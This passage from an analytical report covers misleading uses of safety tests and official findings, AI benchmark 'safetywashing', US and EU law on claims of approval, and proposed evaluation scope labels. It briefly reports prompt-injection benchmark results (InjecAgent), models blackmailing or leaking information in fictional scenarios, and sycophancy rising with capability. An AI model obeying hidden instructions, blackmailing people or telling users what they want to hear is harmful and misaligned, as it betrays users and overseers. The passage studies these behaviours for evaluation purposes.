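NCS4's director told IPVM that the exercise lacked the controls needed for validation and that NCS4's reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". By then, Evolv's chief executive had cited the score to investors as "further validation" of the company's technology.

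Schools, which make up half of Evolv's business, found the scanners harder to use than the blog post suggested. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A buyer therefore needs to know the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same sensitivity, measured in a place where people carry similar things, because students carry laptops and binders that few people bring to a football match.

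### Evolv's other testing claims

In February 2024, Evolv said the UK government's National Protective Security Authority was among the testers that had found its scanners "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC found that the authority does not do this kind of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

Evolv's press release had presented a private test as a government one. Evolv changed it to say that an independent British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanners using the authority's standards. Metrix NDT confirmed that it had tested them but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

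The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had deceived customers about what the scanners could do and about the stadium test. According to Ferguson's summary of the second allegation in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv had called the testers independent without disclosing that it helped design the test and remove negative findings. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true. The settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about testing only if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them.

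Evolv then used the settlement as reassurance. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", and it told parents that the technology works. The FTC's case was about advertising, so a settlement could not show that the scanners were effective. Evolv's claim is also hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

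### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software for home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, it claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", according to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. It also told potential customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

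The US standards agency, NIST, tested IntelliVision's algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and published results showing that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the algorithms were not among the 100 best at recognising that two images showed the same person. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that the company did somewhat better in a different NIST test, which involved searching a database for a match, ranking 74th and 95th in two categories.

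IntelliVision made claims that the government's results contradicted, and the FTC alleged that it had no testing of its own to support them. This differs from HireVue and Evolv, which applied favourable findings too broadly. A statement of the test's scope would not have corrected IntelliVision's claims, but a customer could have found the contradiction by looking up the NIST results.

IntelliVision agreed to a settlement, which the FTC later made final. According to the FTC, the company may now claim that its software is accurate or unbiased only if it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim.

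### When a safety score measures capability

These cases do not show how often developers of general-purpose models overstate their test results, or whether they treat pre-release government testing as an endorsement. Anthropic's launch claim for Claude Fable 5 went further than the threshold judgement in its system card, but one launch does not establish a pattern at Anthropic or across the industry.

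The evidence is better for benchmarks that developers report as measures of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that score well on these benchmarks are simply more capable. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put each test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

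capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The resulting number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −100 percent means the order is reversed.

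| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions about social groups when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
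| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text does not give the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A developer could improve its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

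The pattern did not hold for every benchmark. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so capability alone would hardly explain an improvement on the sycophancy test. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows may correlate more closely with capability than tests of how it tends to behave, but they warned against assuming this without measuring it.

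The choice of metric also matters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and the other is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, differ:

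- First model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Second model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 percent between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

An improvement on a benchmark can be useful even if scores correlate highly with capability. If a model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users benefit, whether the developer was working on truthfulness or on general ability. But a more capable model can also do more harm if someone misuses it, which TruthfulQA does not measure. Progress on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer overall. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

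Ren and colleagues also found that benchmark designers' warnings did not always prevent misuse. The designers of BBQ included the disambiguated questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, not as a measure of bias. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other prominent developers still reported scores on such benchmarks as safety results.

### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported when they released a model. A reader could easily take a good score as evidence that the model is fair, when it may mostly show that the model reasons well.

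Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so a good result on one bias test is limited evidence of how a model would do on another. The differences do not necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" covers many kinds of behaviour and the researchers had to group the benchmarks under broad labels themselves.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a popular measure of general ability. This weak correlation fits Ren and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and behaviour, and it means a developer can't point to a model's general ability as a reason to expect it to behave safely.

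In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They compared benchmarks that measure different behaviours. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

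They found a flaw in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7 percent of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beat five of the 21 models with usable results, although the program would not have distinguished safe records from unsafe ones at all.

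The link with capability also depended on how R-Judge was scored. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to do better on R-Judge when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising safe records (0.16). In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information.

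These results come from small samples of models released in 2024 and 2025, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm in seven models (correlation −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 in 18 models.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did well on one benchmark and poorly on two others. It had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but this may be partly because it was too weak to complete harmful tasks. The score measures what an agent achieves, not whether it refuses. On R-Judge, the model wrongly called 96 percent of the safe records unsafe. On InjecAgent, the hidden instructions succeeded in 68 percent of its valid runs, the second-worst result of the 18. A company that chose it to read customers' emails because of its AgentHarm score would have picked one of the models most vulnerable to instructions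 hidden in those emails.

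## What does the law say about citing an official finding as proof of safety?

The FTC brought its cases against Evolv and IntelliVision under a general ban on deceptive business practices. For some products, US law specifically bars companies from presenting a routine official step, such as registration, as an endorsement. These rules deal mainly with false impressions of approval, so they are less useful against a company that cites a real finding but leaves out its limits.

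### Medical devices

For most devices that FDA reviews before sale, the manufacturer notifies FDA, which decides whether the device is similar enough to one already on the market. If FDA finds this "substantial equivalence", it clears the device for sale without full approval. Full approval, mainly for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Under *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 807.97), a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that "creates an impression of official approval" by citing its compliance with the notification procedure has misbranded the device, which is illegal.

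In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that FDA's clearance of a pacemaker did not stop a patient from suing Medtronic for negligent design after the device failed. Medtronic had argued that the clearance amounted to a federal requirement for the design, which a state court could not override. The Court rejected this and quoted the appeals court's remark that the clearance process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". FDA had only compared the pacemaker with devices sold before 1976, when the current system began, and if those older devices were dangerous, the newer one could be too. In its clearance letter, FDA had warned Medtronic not to suggest that the device had official approval.

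The Court's remark about equivalence in *Lohr* does not show that FDA ignores the safety of cleared devices. The Court accepted that FDA may consider safety when it reviews these devices, and it was discussing a product cleared in the 1980s. Since 1990, a new device that uses different technology has had to be as safe and effective as the older device it is compared with.

There is some evidence that FDA enforces this rule. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm article, describes warning letters that FDA sent under it and under a similar rule on registering a device factory. FDA uses warning letters to demand corrections. They are not court judgements, and they do not show how many companies FDA missed. FDA has used nearly the same wording for cosmetics companies that file product information with it.

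Until 1997, US law barred drug and device makers from mentioning FDA approval in their advertising, even when the approval was genuine. Congress repealed that ban, but Title 21 of the U.S. Code still forbids companies to use in their promotion "any reference to any report or analysis" that FDA gives them after an inspection. The remaining ban saves the agency from deciding which references are misleading, but it also keeps some accurate information from buyers.

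### Securities

The law on selling securities comes closest to the problem of the closed investigation. A company must generally register securities with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering them to the public, and the SEC can issue a stop order if the registration is misleading. Buyers may assume that an investment is sound because the SEC has not objected.

Under *Unlawful representations*, a section of the U.S. Code (15 USC 77w), neither a security's registration nor the lack of a stop order means that the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to, such security". Since 1933, it has been unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. A companion section (15 USC 78z) applies the same principle to any "action or failure to act" by the SEC or the Federal Reserve Board under the main law on securities trading.

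The second section would cover a seller who told buyers that a company's shares must be sound because the SEC had investigated the company and taken no action. Evolv drew a similar conclusion about its scanners from what the FTC had left out of its case, but these rules did not apply because Evolv was selling scanners rather than shares.

The SEC also makes companies print a notice on the cover of a prospectus, warning that it has not approved the securities and that claiming otherwise is a crime. In 2018 it sued to stop Blockvest, a cryptocurrency offering that falsely claimed SEC approval, but it relied on general laws against fraud and unregistered sales. The specific ban on claiming SEC approval may therefore have more effect through the printed notice than through prosecutions.

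### Tobacco and pesticides

FDA has regulated tobacco since 2009, although no tobacco product is safe. Smokers could easily misunderstand a claim that a cigarette meets FDA requirements. Congress therefore barred anyone from stating or implying to consumers that FDA has approved or endorsed a tobacco product or considers it safe (21 USC 331(tt)). The ban also covers claims that a product is "safe or less harmful by virtue of" FDA's regulation, inspection or requirements.

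Pesticide makers must register their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews the labels. Under the labelling rule, 40 CFR 156.10 (reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller), a label is misleading if it implies that the product is "recommended or endorsed by any agency of the Federal Government", or if it uses a "true statement" to give "a false or misleading impression to the purchaser". The brochure for the 2024 Alder quoted the regulator accurately, but under a photograph of the wrong car. A pesticide label that did the same with the wrong product would be misleading under the second condition.

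EPA also explained in its *Label Review FAQ*, from around 2008, that it had generally not allowed the word "safe" in labelling because it considered the word false or misleading. Under the rule, adding "when used as directed" does not make the claim acceptable. A Boehringer Ingelheim executive used that exact phrase about the safety of Pradaxa.

The EPA sees a label before the product goes on sale, so it can stop a bad claim without taking anyone to court. It has less control over advertisements and sellers' websites, and it lists the kinds of misleading claims people may see there.

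| Rule | What the authority did | What a seller may not suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 21 CFR 807.97 | Found the device equivalent to an older one | That FDA officially approved it |
| Securities, 15 USC 77w | Let a registration take effect, or issued no stop order | That the SEC verified the registration or approved the investment |
| Securities, 15 USC 78z | Acted, or failed to act | That the authority approved the investment |
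| Tobacco, 21 USC 331(tt) | Regulated or inspected the product | That FDA approved it, or that FDA's oversight makes it safer |
| Pesticides, 40 CFR 156.10 | Registered the product and accepted its label | That a federal agency recommends or endorses it |

Most of these rules would not have prevented Boehringer Ingelheim's press release about the bleeding query, even if they had covered drugs, because the company left out FDA's caveats but did not claim any new approval. General misbranding law is more useful because courts applying it consider what a drug's labelling or advertising fails to reveal. Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misbranding over its claims about OxyContin, and prosecutors did not need a special rule about official approval.

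NHTSA's closing sentence in the Autopilot file resembles the securities rule because it warns readers not to treat the agency's inaction as a finding. But the warning has no legal force, so a carmaker that ignores it breaks the law only if its own claim is deceptive.

### Official findings as evidence in court

A vehicle manufacturer sued in the US cannot escape liability simply by arguing that its product met the regulator's standards. Under 49 USC 30103(e), meeting a federal vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common-law liability includes ordinary claims for damages, such as negligence, so a jury can find that a car was badly designed even though it met every standard.

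The protection for injured people is not absolute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Justice Department's brief quoted an earlier version of the same clause on liability, but the Supreme Court still blocked the suit, five to four, because requiring airbags in every such car would have conflicted with the government's decision to introduce a mix of restraints gradually. The Court did not find that Honda's design was safe.

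If a lawsuit goes ahead, the manufacturer can usually present its compliance as evidence, and the jury weighs it with the other evidence. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas and Colorado, for example, presume that a manufacturer that met the relevant government standards is not liable, though the injured person can rebut this.

For medical devices, whether FDA's review blocks a lawsuit depends on the kind of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval bars common-law claims about a device's safety or effectiveness. In *Lohr*, the Court had put the average full review at 1,200 hours and the average equivalence review at 20, so it makes sense that full approval has more legal effect. But the effect also depends on the statute. FDA reviews new drugs thoroughly too, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a patient sue over the warnings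 on an FDA-approved drug. Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices, but not for prescription drugs.

The law is less clear about what a closed defect investigation proves in court. The clause on vehicle liability covers standards, and an investigation that ends without a recall does not test a car against a standard, so judges must rely on the ordinary rules of evidence. In federal civil trials, Rule 803(8) allows factual findings from an official investigation unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it.

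Tesla could offer the 2017 Autopilot report under the first rule. An injured driver could object that the agency had left out millions of miles, or that jurors would mistake "no defect trend" for "no defect". The Supreme Court has not decided how much weight such a report deserves, and one trial judge's ruling on evidence does not bind another, so one judge could admit the report and another could exclude it.

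The General Motors ignition switch shows why courts should not treat a regulator's inaction as conclusive. NHTSA had decided not to investigate the airbag failures. Later, an engineer working for the family of a driver who had died found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. If NHTSA's decision had barred the family's lawsuit, the engineer would probably never have examined the switch.

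### The free speech objection

Soon after Congress passed the 2009 rule, tobacco companies argued that the government should not stop them from stating a fact, such as that their products meet federal requirements. They challenged only the last part of the rule, which concerns claims that FDA's oversight makes a product safer, and argued that it went far beyond preventing misleading speech.

A federal district court agreed with them in 2010. The rule covers statements made "through the media", which the judge read as including statements by journalists, doctors, scientists and politicians. Restrictions on their speech must pass a very demanding constitutional test, which the government had not tried to meet.

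The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012). It first interpreted the rule more narrowly, as applying only to the industry's commercial speech, because the phrase "through the media" appears between references to labelling and advertising, and the whole list concerns statements directed to consumers about a tobacco product. The US Constitution gives commercial speech less protection than political debate, and none if it is misleading.

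The court then held that the forbidden claims were "inherently misleading and patently false". Its argument depended on the words "by virtue of". One tobacco product may be less harmful than another, and FDA's review may confirm this, but the review does not make it less harmful. FDA's job with tobacco also differs from its job with drugs, which it must ensure are safe and effective.

All three judges upheld the rule. Two of them added that the third should not have suggested that a more lenient test, meant for required disclosures, could also justify a ban. In their view, the ban was constitutional simply because the claims were misleading and false. In April 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America*. That left the ruling in place, but it does not mean the Court agreed with it.

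The same decision also shows the limits on such rules. The court struck down a ban on colour and images in most tobacco advertising because many images deceive nobody. But it upheld a requirement that the FDA review claims of reduced risk before companies make them. The companies had proposed disclaimers instead, but the court accepted Congress's finding that consumers misread such claims even with a disclaimer.

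A similar rule for AI evaluations would be harder to defend. FDA's oversight does not make a cigarette safe, whereas a government test of an AI model might lead the developer to fix a dangerous flaw. By banning developers from mentioning such a test, Congress would suppress a true and possibly useful statement. A ban only on claiming that the test amounted to official approval would be easier to defend. So would a required disclaimer, because US courts generally let the government require factual disclosures that are reasonably related to preventing deception.

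### US rules that apply to AI companies

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, with no exemption for AI companies. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, so even a literally true statement can break the law. If a company advertises that tests prove its claim, it must have those tests. A 2024 FTC rule against impersonating the government also bars businesses from falsely implying that a government body endorses them.

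In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not show that either company deceived anyone.

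California's SB 53 directly regulates claims about AI risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists it as enacted on 29 September 2025. The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. It prohibits "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

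SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and that only the state's attorney general can sue to recover them.

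SB 53 might well apply if a developer announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk only because it had not crossed one weapons threshold. It is less likely to apply to Anthropic's statement that it had made Claude Fable 5 "safe for general use", which does not mention a particular risk. It would not cover a misleading score on a bias test or HireVue's use of its audit, because neither concerns catastrophic risk.

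Large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The public can check a company's claims against these disclosures. But readers may take an evaluator's involvement as a sign of approval, and the law does not require the developer to say what question the evaluator was trying to answer.

### What the European CE marking certifies

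The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to carry the CE marking already used on toys and electrical goods. The provider uses the marking to declare that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

An authority grants type approval for a car, but the provider of an AI system usually applies the CE marking itself. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only the provider assesses the system. Some biometric systems need an independent assessment, and so does AI in certain products that already require one, such as many medical devices.

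A CE marking therefore does not mean that the EU has tested a system or found it safer than its rivals. A substantial change to the system also requires a new assessment. This should make it harder for a company to apply an old finding to a very different version, though the company itself will often decide whether a change is substantial.

General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, do not receive the CE marking, and the Act places separate obligations on their developers. If a company builds a hiring tool on one of these models, the marking covers the hiring tool, and the model's developer could not cite it as evidence that the model is safe for other uses.

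### The gap for AI evaluations

Under 21 CFR 807.97, it is misbranding to suggest that a device's clearance amounts to official approval. No US federal rule does the same for AI evaluations, but a developer that falsely claimed government approval could still violate the FTC's general rules. EU consumer law likewise prohibits traders from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

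A true but incomplete statement is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer advertises that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested its model before release, but the institute tested only whether the model could help with cyberattacks. A hospital might be reassured about the model's medical advice. The developer has not claimed approval, and the EU rule protects consumers, not hospitals buying software. SB 53 would probably not apply either, because bad medical advice is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The FTC could act, but it would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. For medical devices, FDA has settled much of the question of what is misleading in advance.

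Congress could adapt the securities rule to fill part of this gap. It could provide that neither a government test of an AI model nor an agency's failure to object counts as government approval of the model, and make it unlawful to tell customers otherwise. Developers could still mention the test. The hospital would know that the model had no official approval, but not that the institute had tested only for cyberattacks.

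## How could an evaluation be labelled, and would readers heed the label?

A hospital could learn what an AI model's evaluators had and had not tested from a scope label, a short standard statement attached to a finding. Regulators and AI researchers have designed most of the parts such a label needs, but the evidence on whether people take notice of labels is mixed.

### What drug regulators already ask for

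The part of a US drug label that says what the drug is for may include "limitations of use". These warn doctors about patients or situations that the approval does not cover, or for which the evidence is doubtful. For example, the label of the diabetes drug Ozempic long said that nobody had studied it in patients with a history of pancreatitis.

The drug company writes the label, and FDA reviews and approves it. Important limits can still be missing, and *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives two examples. The leader of FDA's review team for the sleeping pill Rozerem wrote that its effect was of "marginal clinical significance", but the label did not mention this. The label of Zometa, a drug for cancer patients with too much calcium in their blood, warned that an unapproved higher dose damaged the kidneys, but omitted that the death rate in the trials had risen from 19 to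 33 percent at that dose.

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) asks companies to set the limits of an AI model's use before they test it. The guidance covers models that help produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the "question of interest", meaning the specific question, decision or concern the model addresses. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will do, how its output will be used, and whether other evidence will help answer the question. In the remaining five steps, the company assesses the risk of a wrong decision, plans tests of the model, runs them, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

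In one of FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The question of interest is which participants are low-risk, and the context of use is that the model's output alone will determine who goes home. FDA rates this as high risk, because a mistake could kill someone and no other check would catch it. In a second example, an AI system checks how full each vial of a drug is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the decision depends less on the model, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

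A model can therefore be good enough for one context of use but not another. A company that wanted to use the first model with a different drug would have to define a new context of use and could not just cite the old assessment.

In June 2026, the FDA still called the guidance a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and even a final version would only be a recommendation. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported the next month that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about the agency's AI plans.

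### Formats for AI evaluations

The early format for AI was the model card, which researchers proposed in 2019. It describes a model, its intended uses and its test results, and developers have since expanded it into system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found little consistency in how much developers reveal about their tests. They also point out that developers sometimes alter a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice biology test into one with open-ended questions. The change may have improved the test, but a reader could easily compare the new score with older ones under the same name.

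STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. It consists of more than 20 questions about a report. Some are basic, such as which exact version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how uncertain the scores are. Others concern the decision, such as which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and what evidence would show that the report's conclusion was wrong. Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, which a report that followed STREAM would have included.

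McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could do well by describing a poor test in perfect detail. They also accept that some details could help an attacker. In such cases, they want the developer to show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Outsiders can also use STREAM as a checklist, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025.

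Later proposals cover more kinds of test. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a five-part questionnaire on a test's context, scope, structure, method and alignment. It documents the test rather than a result, so the same sheet could accompany every model tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) follows an evaluation from start to finish and is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who carry out or use evaluations.

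None of these formats shows how hard an outsider looked for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies, and this depends partly on what the auditors could see. The levels address the problem with closed defect investigations, where "no defect found" can follow either a review of complaints or a demanding track test. However, the proposal covers a company's safety and security practices as a whole, so a high level would not mean that a particular model was safe.

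### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The writer starts with that claim, splits it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, whereas the formats above start with a test and describe it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, and some AI developers and researchers want to use them for AI models.

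Suppose the maker of the Alder wants to claim that the 2024 car's brakes are safe for ordinary driving. Its safety case might include these claims:

- The brakes keep their pressure during repeated hard stops (evidence: track tests).
- The new software detects a loss of pressure (evidence: tests with deliberately damaged brakes).
- Drivers notice the warning in time to stop (evidence: a trial with ordinary drivers).

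The regulator's closed investigation supports none of these claims. At most, it supports a fourth, that owners of the 2022 car seldom complained. Readers could tell at once from the safety case, but not from the brochure, whether the manufacturer had any other evidence.

A safety case can still fail if its writers already believe the conclusion. A British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry concluded that work on the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

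### A one-page scope label

The label below combines these formats. No agency or AI developer uses it, and nobody has tested it. The decision question comes from FDA's draft guidance, the fields on version, comparator and precision come mainly from STREAM, and the field on what was not tested comes from the limitations of use on drug labels. The last two fields have looser precedents. The list of events that would end a finding's validity draws on FDA's advice that companies keep checking an AI model because its performance can change when it receives new kinds of data. The list of unsupported claims resembles the notice on a prospectus, but it names particular claims instead of denying approval in general.

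This is how the label might look for NHTSA's 2017 crash-rate comparison.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision question | Did crashes rise after Tesla installed Autosteer, which would be a reason to investigate further? |
| Product and version | Teslas from model years 2014 to 2016, with the Autosteer software of that period |
| Population and conditions | All driving on all roads, whether or not Autosteer was on |
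| Outcome | Crashes in which an airbag deployed, per million miles |
| Comparator | Teslas before installation, mostly without a full record of their earlier mileage |
| Source of data | Tesla's own records |
| Precision | 86 airbag deployments before and 192 after; exact mileage at installation known for only 5,714 of 43,781 cars |
| Not tested | Autosteer in use; the effect of other safety features that Tesla added in the same period |
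| Events that end its validity | A major change to the software or sensors; a correction to the mileage data |
| Claims it does not support | "Autopilot cuts crashes by 40 percent"; "these cars have no defects" |

The precision field needs care. A statistician given only NHTSA's totals might have entered a confidence interval:

- Ratio of the two rates: 0.814 ÷ 1.327 = 0.613
- Standard error of its logarithm: √(1/86 + 1/192) = 0.130
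- 95 percent interval for the ratio: 0.613 × e^(±1.96 × 0.130), or 0.48 to 0.79

This corresponds to a fall of between 21 and 52 percent. The range makes the evidence of an improvement look more solid than it is, because it assumes that the mileage is right, and the missing miles were a much bigger problem than chance. The number of cars with a known mileage at installation is more informative. If NHTSA's staff had been required to report that number, they might have noticed the problem themselves, and a journalist could have asked about the other 38,000 cars.

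The second label is for the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices tried to do laboratory work with and without AI.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision question | None; a research question about whether AI helps novices with laboratory work similar to building a virus |
| Product and version | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without their usual safety filters |
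| Population and conditions | 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, each working alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions |
| Outcome | Completing all three central tasks within eight weeks |
| Comparator | The internet without AI models |
| Source of data | A randomised trial; the staff who assessed samples did not know which group they came from |
| Precision | 4 of 77 succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without; the results are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely |
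| Not tested | Experts, teams, longer projects, later models, and the versions sold to the public |
| Events that end its validity | The release of a clearly more capable model or of better tools for biology |
| Claims it does not support | "AI gives novices no help"; "current models are safe"; "5 percent of novices could make a weapon" |

This label would have been out of date by its own terms almost as soon as the trial was published, though the result would still describe the 2025 models.

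The evaluator should fill in the label, and the company whose product was evaluated should not be able to edit it. HireVue changed the meaning of its auditors' conclusion by replacing one word, and Evolv helped shape the stadium report that it later called independent. For tests that a developer runs on its own models, an outside reviewer could at least check the last three fields, where the developer has most to gain from being vague.

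### Trials of the drug facts box

The best evidence for labels comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box, a one-page table of what happened to patients with and without a drug. The FDA has approved Abilify, an antipsychotic, as an additional treatment for depression. Its label stated only that the drug reduced scores on a depression scale more than placebo did. Their box shows that the average benefit was 3 extra points on a 60-point scale, and that an additional 21 percent of patients developed severe restlessness.

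Schwartz and Woloshin report that in a randomised trial with 231 people, 68 percent of those who saw drug advertisements with a facts box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the standard advertisements. Earlier studies had found that most people could read the facts box correctly. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* describes a randomised survey in which facts boxes and other new formats also did better than the standard leaflet.

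In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin published a larger trial, with 2,944 US adults, that tested short explanations instead of a full table. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes its two experiments. In the first, participants chose between a drug shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. In the second, they chose between a heartburn drug approved eight years earlier and a new one. One group received no explanation, a second read a brief one, such as "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs", and a third read an explanation and advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

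| What participants read | Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | Chose the older heartburn drug |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 34% |
| A brief explanation | 71% | 53% |
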